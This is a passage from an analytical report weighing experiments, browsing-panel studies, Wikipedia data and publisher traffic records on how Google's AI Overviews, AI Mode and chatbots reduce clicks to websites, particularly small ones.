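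The kind of search also matters. In the June revision, removing overviews added 0.26 clicks to each informational search, such as the orchid question (71% of searches). The researchers found no clear effect on searches for a particular website (18%) or searches to buy or do something (12%), but those groups were small, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected. Still, a nursery's shop seems to be at less risk than its advice pages.

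Some people relied on overviews more than others did. Removing them added 0.32 clicks per search for people over 37, the median age, and 0.18 for everyone else. It added 0.28 for people comfortable with AI tools and 0.15 for those less comfortable. The effect could grow if more people become comfortable with AI.

Clicks on links inside the overview replaced few of the clicks that websites lost. Agarwal and Sen put them at about 8% of all clicks, and Radsch puts them at 7% of clicks on searches with an overview. At 0.37 clicks per search, 7% is about one click for every 38 overviews, spread across all the cited sites.

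### The loss across all searches

The 38% and 39.8% figures apply only to searches with an overview. Over all searches, the loss is smaller. Take 100 searches, of which 42 produce an overview, and use the control group's click rate for the other 58:

clicks with overviews = 42 × 0.38 + 58 × 0.63 = 52.5

clicks without overviews = 42 × 0.61 + 58 × 0.63 = 62.2

Outside websites lose 9.7 clicks per 100 searches, or between 15% and 16%. The June figures give about 16%.

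Agarwal and Sen also report an average of 0.52 clicks per search across all searches in the control group and 0.64 in the group without overviews, which would make the fall 19%. That comparison includes the small difference on searches where the extension changed nothing, so it probably overstates the effect. Among the 713 people in the two groups who stayed for the full two weeks, the control group averaged 51 clicks per person to outside sites and the other group 60, a fall of just under 15%.

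These calculations assume that overviews don't change how much people search. The control group averaged 98 searches and the other group about five fewer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the margin of error was about 17 searches either way, so a moderate change is still possible. If overviews made people search 10% more, the extra clicks would make up for about half the loss.

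The total also depends on how often Google shows overviews. Pew found them on 18% of searches in March 2025, and at that rate the same effect per search would have reduced clicks to websites by about 7%. Aral, Li and Zuo found them on 67% of the queries they chose to test. If overviews appeared on that share of ordinary searches, the loss would be about 25%, assuming people responded to the new overviews as they did to the old ones. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* estimates that Wikipedia's visits from search fell by only about 5%, according to Southern (2026) in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, but that average also includes searches that had no overview.

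How much a site loses depends on which searches bring people to it. The invented site with a 25% profit margin and 70% of its visits from search would break even if it lost 36% of its search visits. An average loss of 15% would leave it in profit. If every search that led people to it produced an overview, it would lose about 38% of those visits and become unprofitable. AI Overviews could therefore close some sites while the average site survives.

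### Google's claim about better clicks

Google has replied to publishers that it sends them better visitors. PPC Land reports that Liz Reid, who runs Google Search, called clicks from AI Overviews "higher-quality clicks", saying that these visitors have more intention to buy and spend more time on the site. According to Radsch, Google also said in 2025 that total click volume was stable, but published no data to support either claim.

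If overviews mostly removed pointless visits, the remaining visits would be better on average. Agarwal and Sen tested this in the June revision by measuring whether people who clicked used the back button to return to the results, whether they left within ten seconds without doing anything, and how long they stayed on the page. They found no meaningful difference between the groups on any measure.

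About 40% of the clicks in the group without overviews were clicks that an overview would have prevented. Suppose people leave at once on 50% of those visits and on 30% of the others. The overall rate would then be 38% in the group without overviews and 30% in the control group, which saw them. A gap of eight points should be fairly easy to see in this much data. But if the rate for the lost visits were only five points worse than for the others, the groups would differ by just two points, and the researchers might miss it. The results are therefore strong evidence against the idea that overviews mainly remove worthless clicks, and weaker evidence that the lost clicks were exactly as good as the others.

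The three measures suit sites funded by advertising, which earn more when people stay and read. They do not cover purchases or subscriptions, so the part of Google's claim about intention to buy remains untested.

Google's claim about total volume is harder to judge. An experiment compares clicks with and without overviews, whereas Google was presumably comparing one year with another. If people search more each year, clicks could stay level even though overviews reduce them by 15%. A site owner with steady traffic might therefore still be losing visits to overviews.

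At the end of the two weeks, the researchers asked people how satisfied they were with Google, how good its information was and how easy it was to find things. The group without overviews gave practically the same scores as the control group, around 4 out of 5. These results give little support to another argument Google could make, that overviews improve search enough to justify the loss of clicks. Agarwal told Seufert that overviews might bring small gains in convenience that people had forgotten by the time of the survey. He suggested that people use an overview when it is shown but don't miss it when it isn't. This is hard to reconcile with Peyronnet's model, in which users always prefer the direct answer.

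### AI Mode and the second experiment

The 295 people whom Agarwal and Sen sent to AI Mode clicked even less. They made 0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.52 in the control group, and 70% of their searches ended without a click, compared with 60%. But many of them removed the extension or installed another one to get the ordinary results back. Those who stayed probably minded AI Mode least and may also have been less interested in clicking on links. If so, the comparison overstates how much AI Mode reduces clicks to websites.

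The way Agarwal and Sen counted searches biases the results in the opposite direction. Someone using AI Mode may ask several questions in a row. The researchers counted the whole conversation as one search and added up all its clicks, which raises the number of clicks per search. Nobody knows which bias is larger, and the researchers treat these results as exploratory.

Wang, Gleason, Bart and colleagues (2026) tested AI Mode in an experiment with 1,100 people, reported in *AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals Without Improving User Experience*. Like Agarwal and Sen, they registered their plan in advance and studied people's everyday use of Google. They removed both AI Overviews and AI Mode for some participants and gave others only AI Mode. Dobler (2026) reports in *Studie* that the changes lasted a week.

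Wang and colleagues found that removing the AI features raised the click-through rate by 8.8 percentage points, while using only AI Mode lowered it by 18.8 points (summarised in Lazuk 2026, *Examining New Research*). The click-through rate is the share of searches that lead to a click on an outside website. Based on Agarwal and Sen's zero-click figures, 40% of all searches in their control group led to an outside click, compared with 50% in the group without overviews and 30% in the AI Mode group. Removing overviews therefore raised the rate by 10 points, close to Wang and colleagues' result, although the treatments differed slightly.

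The two estimates for AI Mode, 10 and 18.8 points, are much further apart. Counting each conversation as one search may explain part of the gap, because a long conversation has more chances to produce a click. The experiments consistently show that AI Mode reduces clicks by more than overviews do, compared with Google as it is now, but the size of the reduction is still quite uncertain.

People who had only AI Mode also disliked it in both experiments. In Agarwal and Sen's June revision, their satisfaction was 1.14 points lower on the five-point scale, even though the unhappiest people had probably left. Wang and colleagues found less trust and a weaker sense of control. Participants complained that AI Mode showed too few sources and made it hard to reach a particular website. They had fewer but longer search sessions.

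AI Mode raised the use of Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo by 11.2 percentage points, according to Lazuk. Websites may recover some lost visits through those search engines, in which case the fall in clicks from Google overstates the total fall in search visits. But both teams forced AI Mode on people who had not asked for it. People who choose it may like it better and have less reason to switch to another search engine.

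### From searchers to small sites

Both experiments are good evidence that Google's AI features cause people to visit fewer websites. The size of the effect for everyone else is less certain. Agarwal and Sen studied only desktop users of Chrome in the United States who were willing to have their browsing recorded for money. Many searches happen on phones, where an overview fills more of the screen. Radsch plausibly expects the loss to be larger on phones, but neither experiment can confirm it.

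The experiment also lasted only two weeks. Sen told Seufert that people might learn to scroll past overviews, which would shrink the effect. The effect could also grow if Google moves more searches to AI Mode. Because the researchers changed Google for only a few hundred people, publishers had no reason to respond. If Google removed overviews for everyone, some publishers might write more, and the order of the results could change.

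Neither team reports results by size of site. Wang and colleagues found that AI Mode reduced clicks to news sites, Reddit and Wikipedia, which include some of the largest sites on the web. Sen told Seufert he fears that smaller publishers will lose most, but he didn't present this as a finding. Small sites would lose a larger share of their search visits than large sites if more of their visitors came from informational searches, or if overviews cited them less often. They might lose a smaller share if people searched for them by name, or wanted something a summary can't provide, such as a long account of one grower's failures.

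Sen also said that about a thousand people are too few for reliable results on small subgroups. Comparing all large sites with all small ones may need less data. The April figures imply roughly 14,000 clicks to outside sites on searches for which Google produced an overview, and the extension recorded which links people clicked. If the researchers matched those links to a public ranking of websites by traffic, they could test whether small sites lost a larger share of their clicks.

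## Browsing panels and before-and-after comparisons

The randomized experiments changed what people saw on Google for a week or two, so they could not show whether people gradually stop using Google once they get used to asking a chatbot. Researchers study that with browsing panels, which are groups of people who let a company record the web pages they open. Three teams have used the American panel run by Comscore, a company that measures online audiences. One found that people who took up a chatbot made far fewer visits to small sites, while another found that they visited a wider range of sites than before.

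### How a panel study works

Suppose Ana starts using a chatbot every week in March and Ben starts in September. In February, each makes 30 searches a week on ordinary search engines. By July, Ana makes 22 and Ben makes 28. Ana's searches have fallen by 8, but Ben's have fallen by 2 without a chatbot, perhaps because people search less in summer. The estimated effect of the chatbot is the difference between the two changes:

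effect = (22 − 30) − (28 − 30) = −6 searches a week

Economists call this difference-in-differences. A panel study repeats the calculation for each group of people who started in the same week and averages the results by the number of weeks since they started. Ben makes a better comparison than someone who never uses a chatbot, because he is the kind of person who eventually does. But he can serve as a comparison only until September, so estimates of long-term effects are based on fewer people.

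The method accounts for Ana always having searched more than Ben, and for anything that affects them both equally. It goes wrong if something else changes in Ana's life around the time she starts using the chatbot. If she started using it for a three-month project, she would probably search a lot during the project and less afterwards, and that fall would look like an effect of the chatbot even though it would have happened anyway. A permanent new job that involved more research would hide a real fall. A desktop panel also misses searches that people move to their phones.

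### Fewer visits to smaller sites

*The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* (Padilla, Lam and colleagues, 2025) found a loss for small sites. It tracked the desktop browsing of 2,041 people who took up ChatGPT, Bing Chat or Google's Bard, from November 2022 to October 2023, the first year of ChatGPT. People counted as having taken up a chatbot if they used one in each of three consecutive weeks. Almost all chatbots at the time answered from their training data and gave no links, so the study is about people who switched from web search to tools that mostly could not search the web.

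Before they started using a chatbot, these people made an average of 32.7 searches a week. In the first three weeks they made 18 more than the comparison group. Part of that jump comes from how the group was defined, since only someone busy at a computer will use a chatbot three weeks running. For the next 17 weeks there was no clear difference. From week 20 onwards they made 7.1 fewer searches a week, a fall of 21.7%, although within the margin of error the fall could be anywhere from 1% to 43%.

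Padilla and colleagues suggest that people needed those months to learn what a chatbot could do for them. They also argue that the delay makes other explanations less likely, because a new job, for example, would have to leave a person's searching unchanged for five months and then reduce it. This is a fair point, but a project or college course that ended after five months could produce the same pattern.

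Searches containing a question word fell by a third. Searches for a website by name fell by an estimated 30%, but people made fewer than one of these a week, so the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from no change. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, an account of the research from one of the authors' universities, says that these searches held steady, which the estimate does not establish either. A well-known name may protect a site from chatbots, but these figures do not show that it does.

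To compare large and small sites, Padilla and colleagues ranked every site by its traffic from the whole panel of 1.18 million people. They then divided the list into four groups with roughly equal traffic. These are the changes from week 20 onwards:

| Sites in the group | Weekly page requests per person before | Change | Change as a share of the earlier average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 largest | 832 | +102 | +12% |
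| Next 39 | 943 | −64 | −7% |
| Next 821 | 1,396 | +426 | +31% |
| Remaining 4,532,215 | 1,154 | −482 | −42% |

Only the last change is statistically significant. When the researchers split the list at rank 500 instead, they found no significant fall for sites above that rank and a 26% fall for sites below it.

The 42% figure (41.8% before rounding) is very uncertain, with a margin of error running from about 6% to 78%. A few heavy users also strongly influence the average. Before people took up a chatbot, half of the weekly records contained 309 or fewer requests to the smallest sites, while the mean was 1,154.

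The percentages need careful interpretation because they divide the estimated effect by the average before people took up a chatbot. For online learning platforms, this gives a fall of 222%. Visits cannot fall by more than 100%, so either the people who had not yet started were using these platforms more, or those who had started were unusually active in the week before, which serves as the baseline. The estimated fall in advertising is also larger than the baseline. In slides from September 2025, Padilla and colleagues estimate that the panel's heaviest online shoppers loaded 561 fewer advertisements a week, although their earlier average was only 365. A drop in advertising is plausible if people visit fewer ad-funded pages, but its size is unknown.

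Lost search clicks cannot explain most of the fall in visits to small sites either. Padilla and colleagues separately counted visits that began with a click on a search result. Among the sites that get the fewest such clicks, these visits fell by about 1.0 per person a week from 4.9, or 20.6%, a result that is only weakly significant. One lost visit a week could hardly account for 482 lost page requests, even if the visitor would have read ten more pages. Most of the lost requests must have come from visits that started in other ways, such as from a bookmark or a link on another site.

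Some of the lost requests may have been to education sites. Among people who used those sites, requests to them fell by 152 a week. A student who gets a chatbot to explain a topic may stop opening the course website, and that loss has nothing to do with Google. The 20.6% figure is more relevant to a grower whose readers arrive from search.

Another possible explanation is that people who took up chatbots were using their computers less by then. Padilla and colleagues checked for this by measuring visits to email, shopping and news sites, which a chatbot could not replace at the time. They report no effect, but their estimate from week 20 onwards is a fall of 778 requests a week from an average of 649, with a margin of error about twice the estimate. The check is therefore too imprecise to rule out this explanation. The researchers did adjust their main results for these visits, which should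 remove part of the problem.

Few people had taken up chatbots by then. The 2,041 people in the study were less than 3% of the 74,940 panel members who were active throughout the period. If each of them cut visits to small sites by 42%, those sites lost only about 1% of their traffic from the active panel. The study matters because small sites would lose far more traffic if everyone changed in the same way.

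### More sites after taking up a chatbot

Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Beyond Search*. They studied 4,394 Comscore panel members who started using a chatbot between August 2023 and January 2024, and compared their browsing in the 12 weeks before and after. The number of different websites they visited each week rose immediately and was still higher at the end of the 12 weeks, although the increase had shrunk. Their searches also rose at first and then declined.

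A chatbot might lead people to sites they would not otherwise have found. Or, as Gholami and colleagues acknowledge, people might turn to one when they have a complicated task that involves visiting many sites anyway. Another of their results fits the second explanation. In a week with one chatbot visit, a person made about 6.6 more searches and visited 2.4 more sites than the same person did in a week with none. A single chatbot visit seems unlikely to have caused so many extra searches, but a busy week could easily include more searches, more sites and a chatbot visit.

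Starting in May 2025, Gholami and colleagues also recorded the browsing of 308 people who used Chrome on Windows computers, including the text of their searches and chats. They divided this browsing into sessions, which ended after 30 minutes without activity. Chatbot users visited an average of 20.8 sites in sessions with both a chatbot and a search engine, 17.1 in sessions with only a search engine, and about 6 in sessions with only a chatbot. Sessions with both tools were also longer. After adjusting for session length and differences between people, the researchers found that using both tools added about two sites, and that the number of sites visited was no different between chatbot-only and search-only sessions.

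In the same data, people visited 17.2 sites in search-only sessions where an AI Overview appeared at least once and 12.1 in those where none did. This difference may not mean that overviews encourage browsing, because a longer session with more searches has more chances to include an overview, and Google chooses which searches get one. The gap narrowed to about two sites after adjustment. The randomized experiments are much better evidence of whether overviews encourage browsing.

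The abstract of the February 2026 draft says that traffic from chatbots to other websites is "no more concentrated" than traffic from search. The introduction makes the stronger claim that chatbot traffic is less concentrated, with a lower HHI. Shi and colleagues cite the weaker claim in their November 2026 paper. That claim is true whether chatbot traffic is equally or less concentrated.

### After ChatGPT gained search

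Shi and colleagues' household data cover the period when OpenAI was adding web search to ChatGPT. They compared 1,008 households that took up ChatGPT with households that did so later, much as Padilla and colleagues had done. The two studies divide the weeks slightly differently:

| Time since starting | Change in weekly searches, Padilla and colleagues | Change in weekly searches, Shi and colleagues |
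|---|---|---|
| First 3 or 4 weeks | +18.4 | +8.8 |
| Up to week 19 | −0.3 | −5.7 |
| From week 20 | −7.1 | −13.8 |

The last figure, for weeks 20 to 30, is about 39% of what the households searched before. That is nearly double the earlier estimate, and ChatGPT had improved a great deal in between. But the margin of error runs from 13% to 65%, so the two estimates could easily reflect the same effect.

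OpenAI released ChatGPT's search feature to paying subscribers on October 31, 2024, to free users with an account on December 16, and to everyone else on February 5, 2025. Households that started using ChatGPT after February 5 cut their searches sooner than earlier adopters did. Between weeks 4 and 19 they made 14.8 fewer searches a week, while earlier adopters' searches had hardly changed. That would make sense if web search let ChatGPT replace Google for more questions. However, a test suggested that the two groups' search trends already differed before they started using ChatGPT, and Shi and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory.

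The February release is a cleaner test because OpenAI, rather than the households, chose the date. Shi and colleagues compared 429 households that used Google's Gemini and had never used ChatGPT with 945 that already used ChatGPT without an account. They detected no overall change in ordinary searches, with an estimate of zero and a margin of error of about 3.7 searches a week either way.

Households that had searched less than the median, about 18.5 times a week, made 3.7 fewer searches a week, a fall of 36%. Their recorded ChatGPT use rose by only 0.11 sessions a week, or one extra session every nine weeks. Over those nine weeks they made more than 30 fewer searches, which one session cannot replace. The records include few conversations by people without accounts, so true use may have risen much more. If it didn't, something other than ChatGPT must explain the fall.

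ChatGPT sends few visits to websites. Over ten months, 74.4% of the households that used ChatGPT had no detected clicks on its links, compared with 9.6% for Google. The share of ChatGPT sessions with a click averaged 5.4%. It rose from about 2.6% to a monthly peak of 6.7%, still far below Google's 31.1%.

Many requests to ChatGPT need no website, so some gap is expected. Shi and colleagues could not see what people typed, so they compared sessions with similar browsing within 15 minutes, and the gap remained just as wide. Clicks were most common when people were also browsing programming sites (13.6% of sessions) or academic research (12.9%).

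As well as sending a smaller share of its clicks to ad-supported sites, ChatGPT sent a share to social media that was 15.7 percentage points smaller than Google's and a share to reference sites that was 13.1 points larger. Online software tools also got a larger share, but this may not help them much because ChatGPT makes few referrals. After the February release, visits to these tools from ordinary search fell by an estimated 46%, though this result was only weakly significant and shrank when the researchers used another method.

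### Concentrated per household, dispersed in total

ChatGPT's referrals were less concentrated than Google's overall, but more concentrated within households that clicked often. For example, if one household follows four ChatGPT links, all to an orchid grower's site, and another follows four, all to a site about tax, each household's HHI is 1, but their combined HHI is 0.50.

Suppose each household also follows four links from Google, three to Reddit and one to YouTube. Each household's HHI is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, and the combined HHI is the same because both households visited the same sites in the same proportions. Google's visits are less concentrated than ChatGPT's within each household but more concentrated when the households are combined. The combined figure matters more to website owners because it shows whether visits reach many sites or few.

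Within households, the average index, corrected for the number of sites, was modestly higher for ChatGPT than for Google. It was 0.107 for ChatGPT and 0.075 for Google in weeks with at least five referrals from each service, and 0.130 and 0.077 in weeks with at least ten. The difference disappeared when Shi and colleagues included weeks with only one or two referrals from each service.

Researchers' reading habits show a similar pattern to the overall totals. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) compares readers who reached arXiv, a free collection of research papers, before and after Microsoft launched Bing Chat in February 2023. After the launch, readers who came from Bing opened a more diverse set of papers than those who came from Google. Authors who adopted AI models also cited more books and more recent and less-cited work. News is an exception, with AI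 referrals more concentrated than search referrals.

### AI Overviews and Wikipedia

Besides following people in panels, researchers can follow a website before and after a change in search. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan do this with Wikipedia in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*. Google launched AI Overviews for everyone in the United States in May 2024 but did not begin launching them in the European Union until early 2025. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, whereas most readers of the German and French editions live in Europe. The researchers therefore compared monthly visits from search engines to about half a million English articles with visits to the same articles in German, and separately in French, from December 2023 to December 2024.

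The average English article in the German comparison had 4,222 visits a month from search before May 2024 and 3,559 afterwards, so it kept 84.3% of its visits. A simple before-and-after comparison would blame overviews for a loss of nearly 16%. But the German versions kept only 89.2% of their visits without any overviews, perhaps because people look things up less in summer. The estimated effect is the ratio of the two:

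0.843 / 0.892 = 0.945

That is a fall of about 5.5%. The October 2026 version of the paper gives 5.45% against German and 4.82% against French, or roughly 100 million visits a month.

Agarwal and Sen's experiment found a much larger fall for searches with an overview, but many of Wikipedia's readers never saw one. If the whole loss came from American readers, their visits fell by about 13%, a little less than the 15% to 16% that the experiment implies across all searches. The actual American fall is probably smaller than 13%, because Google also introduced overviews in other countries during 2024.

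The direction of the effect is better established than its size. The estimate assumes that English and German traffic would have moved in parallel without overviews. When Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan tested a false launch date in March, they found no effect, as they should. But the margin for error is fairly small. The German result stays statistically significant only if any later drift between the languages was no more than 40% of the largest change seen before the launch, and the limit for the French result is 35%. A comparison with Japanese gave a fall of 16.5%, but over a shorter period and with a less similar readership.

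Southern reports that Google disputes the referral metric used in the study. Google's Liz Reid made a broader complaint in August 2025, saying that reports of falling clicks relied on "flawed methodologies", according to UCLA Anderson Review. Referral counts do miss people who read about a topic in an overview and later go straight to Wikipedia, as well as the further articles that a lost visitor would have opened, so the total loss could be smaller or larger than the measured loss. But a fault in the count could produce this result only if it began to affect English differently from German and French in about May 2024.

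These numbers come from Wikipedia itself, but many studies of other sites have to use traffic estimates from outside companies. Such estimates can be misleading even when the comparison is sound. *Do Third-Party Web Traffic Estimates Preserve Causal Variation?* (2026) simulates estimates that are smoothed over time and partly based on other sources of traffic. In one simulation, reported traffic rose although true traffic had fallen.

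Two other studies of Wikipedia found no clear fall in use, but they are about chatbots, which people choose to use, whereas this one is about overviews, which reach everyone who searches. Padilla and colleagues found no significant change in visits after people took up a chatbot, but their margin of error runs from a fall of 88% to a rise of 72%, so they could not have detected a loss of 5%. King's College London's *Fears of Wikipedia's end overblown but challenges remain warn researchers* reports no fall in use after ChatGPT's launch, though use grew more slowly in languages where ChatGPT was available, which is still a loss compared with what would otherwise have happened.

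Frequent citation did not protect Wikipedia, which is one of the sources AI answers cite most often. Reddit, which AI answers also cite heavily, may have done better, perhaps because a summary cannot replace taking part in a discussion. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe research by Zhang and colleagues, who found more comments and more commenters in Reddit communities exposed to overviews.

### Why the studies disagree

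Timing explains much of the disagreement about searching. Gholami and colleagues stopped after 12 weeks, but the clear fall in Padilla and colleagues' data began around week 20. Shi and colleagues found both an early rise and a later fall in the same households. Statistical method is a less likely explanation, because Padilla and colleagues got largely similar results when they tried a method like Gholami and colleagues' on their own data.

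The wider range of sites might be temporary too. Padilla and colleagues counted different sites only for education, where people visited about 40% fewer a week from week 20 onwards. Early chatbots could probably replace more visits in education than in any other subject, so this decline may not apply elsewhere. Counting all the different sites that people visit six months after they start using a chatbot would show whether the wider range lasts.

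The studies also count different things. Suppose someone used to open a gardening forum 40 times a week, and now opens it 10 times and eight other sites once each. Gholami and colleagues would record an increase, from one site to nine, while Padilla and colleagues would record a decrease, from 40 visits to 18.

In the same way, ChatGPT can spread its referrals more evenly than Google while visits as a whole become more concentrated. Suppose Google sends out 1,000 visits, 250 of them to small sites. People then move some of their questions to ChatGPT, which removes 100 of Google's visits, including 60 to small sites. ChatGPT sends out only 10 visits, 4 of them to small sites. Small sites now get a larger share of ChatGPT's referrals (40%) than they originally got of Google's (25%), but their total falls from 250 to 194 and their share of all visits falls from 25% to 21%. Findings on the concentration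 of AI referrals are therefore weak evidence of whether small sites are gaining or losing overall.

Finally, "small" in Padilla and colleagues' comparison means every site outside the top 867, which would include many businesses with staff and offices as well as the orchid grower. The average could hide large losses for sites around rank 1,000 and none for hobby sites, or the reverse. Shi and colleagues did not group sites by size. They found that sites with a relatively large share of ChatGPT's referrals tended to have less traffic than those that leaned towards Google, but they compared 250 of the most visited destinations, and the ones that leaned towards ChatGPT included academic publishers and reference sites. Splitting Padilla and colleagues' 4.5 million sites at ranks 10,000 and 100,000 would show more about the less visited sites, though with only 2,041 people the margins of error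 would probably be even wider.

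## Traffic records from websites, by size of site

A panel of a few thousand people visits little-known sites too rarely to measure their traffic well. Websites' own records avoid this problem because they count every visitor. The best-known comparison of traffic by site size comes from Chartbeat, which makes software that publishers install to count their readers. Axios published the comparison in March 2026 in *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* and described it as showing the change over two years.

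| Size of site | Average daily page views | Change in referrals from search |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,000 to 10,000 | −60% |
| Medium | 10,000 to 100,000 | −47% |
| Large | More than 100,000 | −22% |

The invented site with 100,000 visits a month would count as small here. A 60% loss of search visits turned its $500 monthly profit into a $340 loss. A 22% loss would have left it with a profit of about $190. The orchid grower, with 20,000 page views a month, gets fewer than 700 a day and is too small for the table.

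Chatbots replaced very little of this. Page views from ChatGPT more than tripled between December 2024 and December 2025, but all chatbots together still supplied less than 1% of page views. *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025* (Tobitt, 2026) puts ChatGPT alone at 0.02% of referrals. Gardening sites did better than most. According to Chartbeat's *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026), articles on home and garden sites averaged 10.6 page views each from AI systems over about 25 months, compared with 4.8 for news articles. At that rate, a home and garden site with 200 articles would get about 85 page views a month from AI systems.

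Those few visits may also go mainly to big sites. In *AI Search Isn't Replacing Google, It's Layering On Top*, Jarboe (2026) reports, citing the traffic-measurement company Similarweb, that 95% of ChatGPT's outbound clicks go to "just a handful of sites". This is hard to reconcile with the household data from Shi and colleagues. If ten sites shared 95% of the clicks, the HHI would be at least 0.09, about 16 times the value they found.

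### Why Chartbeat's totals differ

Chartbeat's figures for the whole network vary with the starting date and with which Google product they cover:

| Period | Google Search | Google Discover |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 to November 2025 | −21% | −18% |
| November 2024 to November 2025 | −33% | −21% |
| December 2024 to December 2025 | −34% | −16% |

The first two rows come from Tobitt and the third from Chartbeat's own report. Search referrals fell less over two and a half years than over one because they rose by about 18% before falling by a third. If May 2023 is set at 100, November 2025 is 79, and a 33% fall to 79 must have started from about 118.

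Discover is a feed in Google's phone apps that suggests articles to people who haven't searched for anything. Chartbeat counts it as part of search. In February 2026, Discover supplied about 14.9% of page views worldwide, compared with 5.8% from Google Search, according to PPC Land, so their combined total mostly measures Discover. An older Chartbeat study of 565 American and British news sites, described in Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat*, found that traffic from Google was stable, but that traffic also included Discover. Because Discover readers haven't searched for anything, AI answers can't replace their searches, although Google can put summaries in the feed.

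The period of the size table is uncertain too. Axios gives it as two years, but Chartbeat's report labels the same numbers "YoY", meaning year over year. The network totals offer a rough check. Taking the February 2026 shares as a guide to December 2025 and working backwards through the yearly falls gives

before: 5.8 / 0.66 + 14.9 / 0.84 = 26.5

after: 5.8 + 14.9 = 20.7

which is a fall of 22%, the same as for large sites. Large sites supply most of the page views, so the match fits the one-year label. It doesn't rule out two years, because Google Search's share changed little during 2024.

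Newer figures show further losses. *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026) reports that the year-over-year fall in Google Search traffic measured by Chartbeat had reached 40% by September. *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that search supplied 12% of page views on North American sites in the third quarter of 2026, down from 21% a year earlier. The share fell in nine of Chartbeat's ten regions, including Central Asia, where it went from 53% to 33%. In Africa it rose from 41% to 46%. These figures are broken down by region, so they do not show whether the gap between small and large sites has changed.

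Chartbeat says that total traffic has held steady, with average weekly page views down 6% between 2024 and 2025. But small sites could lose much of their traffic with little effect on this total. Chartbeat counted 7.19 billion page views a week in 2025, and its *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* gives the sample as more than 4,000 sites. The average site therefore had up to about 257,000 page views a day, more than 25 times the upper limit for a small site. If small sites supplied 1% of the total and lost half their visits, the total would fall by only 0.5%.

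### What the size gradient can prove

The table is good evidence that Chartbeat's small clients lost a larger share of their search referrals than its large ones, but much weaker evidence that they did so because they were small.

Chartbeat does not say whether it sorted the sites by their traffic at the start of the period or at the end, which could affect the comparison between sizes. Suppose two sites each begin with 12,000 page views a day, all from search, and one loses half while the other loses nothing. If Chartbeat sorted them by their traffic at the end, the first would appear as a small site that lost 50% and the second as a medium site that lost nothing.

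Subject matter could also account for part of the gap, if more of the small sites publish practical advice. According to the Reuters Institute report that Tobitt describes, publishers of lifestyle and practical content, such as weather and TV guides, were more likely to lose traffic. PPC Land cites advertising data from 1,200 publishers in which ad requests fell by 7% on news sites but by 40% to 50% on health and careers sites. AdExchanger reports that People Inc., a large magazine publisher with a lot of recipes and household advice, lost 70% of its Google search referrals in two years, a larger drop than the average small site's.

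Chartbeat's explanation is that large publishers have better-known names and more direct readers. Direct readers keep a site's total traffic up but can't explain why its search referrals fall less, though searches for the site's name might. Suppose AI answers removed 60% of visits from searches about a topic and none from searches for a site's name. A small site that nobody searched for by name would lose 60% of its search visits. For a large site to lose only 22%, about 63% of its search visits would have to come from searches for its name. That is a large share, so name searches probably explain only part of the gap. They may not protect large publishers for long either, since *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing* (Clarkson-Bennett, 2026) argues that visits from people who type a publisher's address or search for its name were already falling for reasons other than AI.

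Chartbeat's clients are mostly news and media companies that pay to study their readers, so they are not typical of the web. A hobby site with 3,000 page views a day is less likely to be among them than a local newspaper of the same size. The size table has no sites with fewer than 1,000 page views a day. Sites also stop supplying data when they close or cancel their subscriptions, which could make the losses of small sites look smaller than they were.

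A broader data set gives a much weaker gradient. SparkToro, a company that sells audience research, used Similarweb's estimates of visits to the million most visited websites. Total visits fell by 12.2% between early 2022 and the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Open web traffic drops 12% since 2022 despite 24% more users*. Combining that fall with each group's share of visits gives an approximate change for the group. (The first shares are from one quarter earlier than the total, and the last row is what remains after subtracting the others.)

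| Rank by visits | Share, late 2021 | Share, third quarter of 2026 | Approximate change in visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 22.5% | 24.4% | −5% |
| 11 to 100 | 10.8% | 11.8% | −4% |
| 101 to 5,000 | 26.3% | 25.9% | −14% |
| 5,001 to 100,000 | 26.7% | 25.1% | −17% |
| 100,001 to 1,000,000 | 13.7% | 12.8% | −18% |

The lower groups lost more, but the differences are small below rank 100. These figures cover visits from every source, so they should fall less than search referrals. They also track ranks rather than individual sites, so if a site at rank 50,000 collapses and a new one takes its place, the group's traffic stays the same. Axios' *Web rot rising* (2026) reports a similar pattern at the top, where older leading websites lost more than 11% of their traffic in five years while the current top 1,000, including newcomers, held steady at about 300 billion visits a month. The million-site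 data suggest that the traffic available to small sites has shrunk modestly, but the particular sites that were ranked in 2021 could still have lost heavily.

### Ranking changes before AI Overviews

Google also changed which sites it ranked highly. In September 2023 it updated its "helpful content" system, which aimed to demote pages written mainly to attract search visits. In March 2024 it changed its main ranking system, and later said that low-quality, unoriginal content in its results had fallen by 45%. Many owners of independent sites reported severe traffic losses after one or both updates. AI Overviews launched in May 2024, so they could not have caused losses that began before then.

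Whether these updates can explain Chartbeat's gradient depends on which period the table covers, which is disputed. If it covers two years, it probably includes the March 2024 update but not the one in September 2023. If it covers one year, both updates came too early to matter. But Google kept changing its rankings, and PPC Land reports that some news sites lost their Discover traffic within 48 hours of an update in December 2025.

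The size of the loss also suggests more than one cause. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, overviews removed about 40% of clicks on the searches that had them. A site could lose 60% from overviews alone only if nearly all its search visits came from such searches and it lost more than average on each. That is possible for a page that usually ranks third, but unlikely for a whole group of sites. Lower rankings, less traffic from Discover and people moving to chatbots could account for the rest.

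Site owners can often tell these causes apart using Search Console, Google's free reporting tool, which records how often a page appeared in results, its average position and its clicks. Suppose a page used to appear 10,000 times a month in second place and get 400 clicks, but now gets only 160. If it still appears 10,000 times in second place, something on the results page is probably keeping people from clicking. If it has dropped to ninth place, the lower ranking is the more likely cause. If it appears only 4,000 times, but with the same position and click rate, people are probably searching for the subject less. Researchers could estimate how much each cause contributed by collecting these records from a few thousand small and large sites, matched by subject.

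### Zero-click shares

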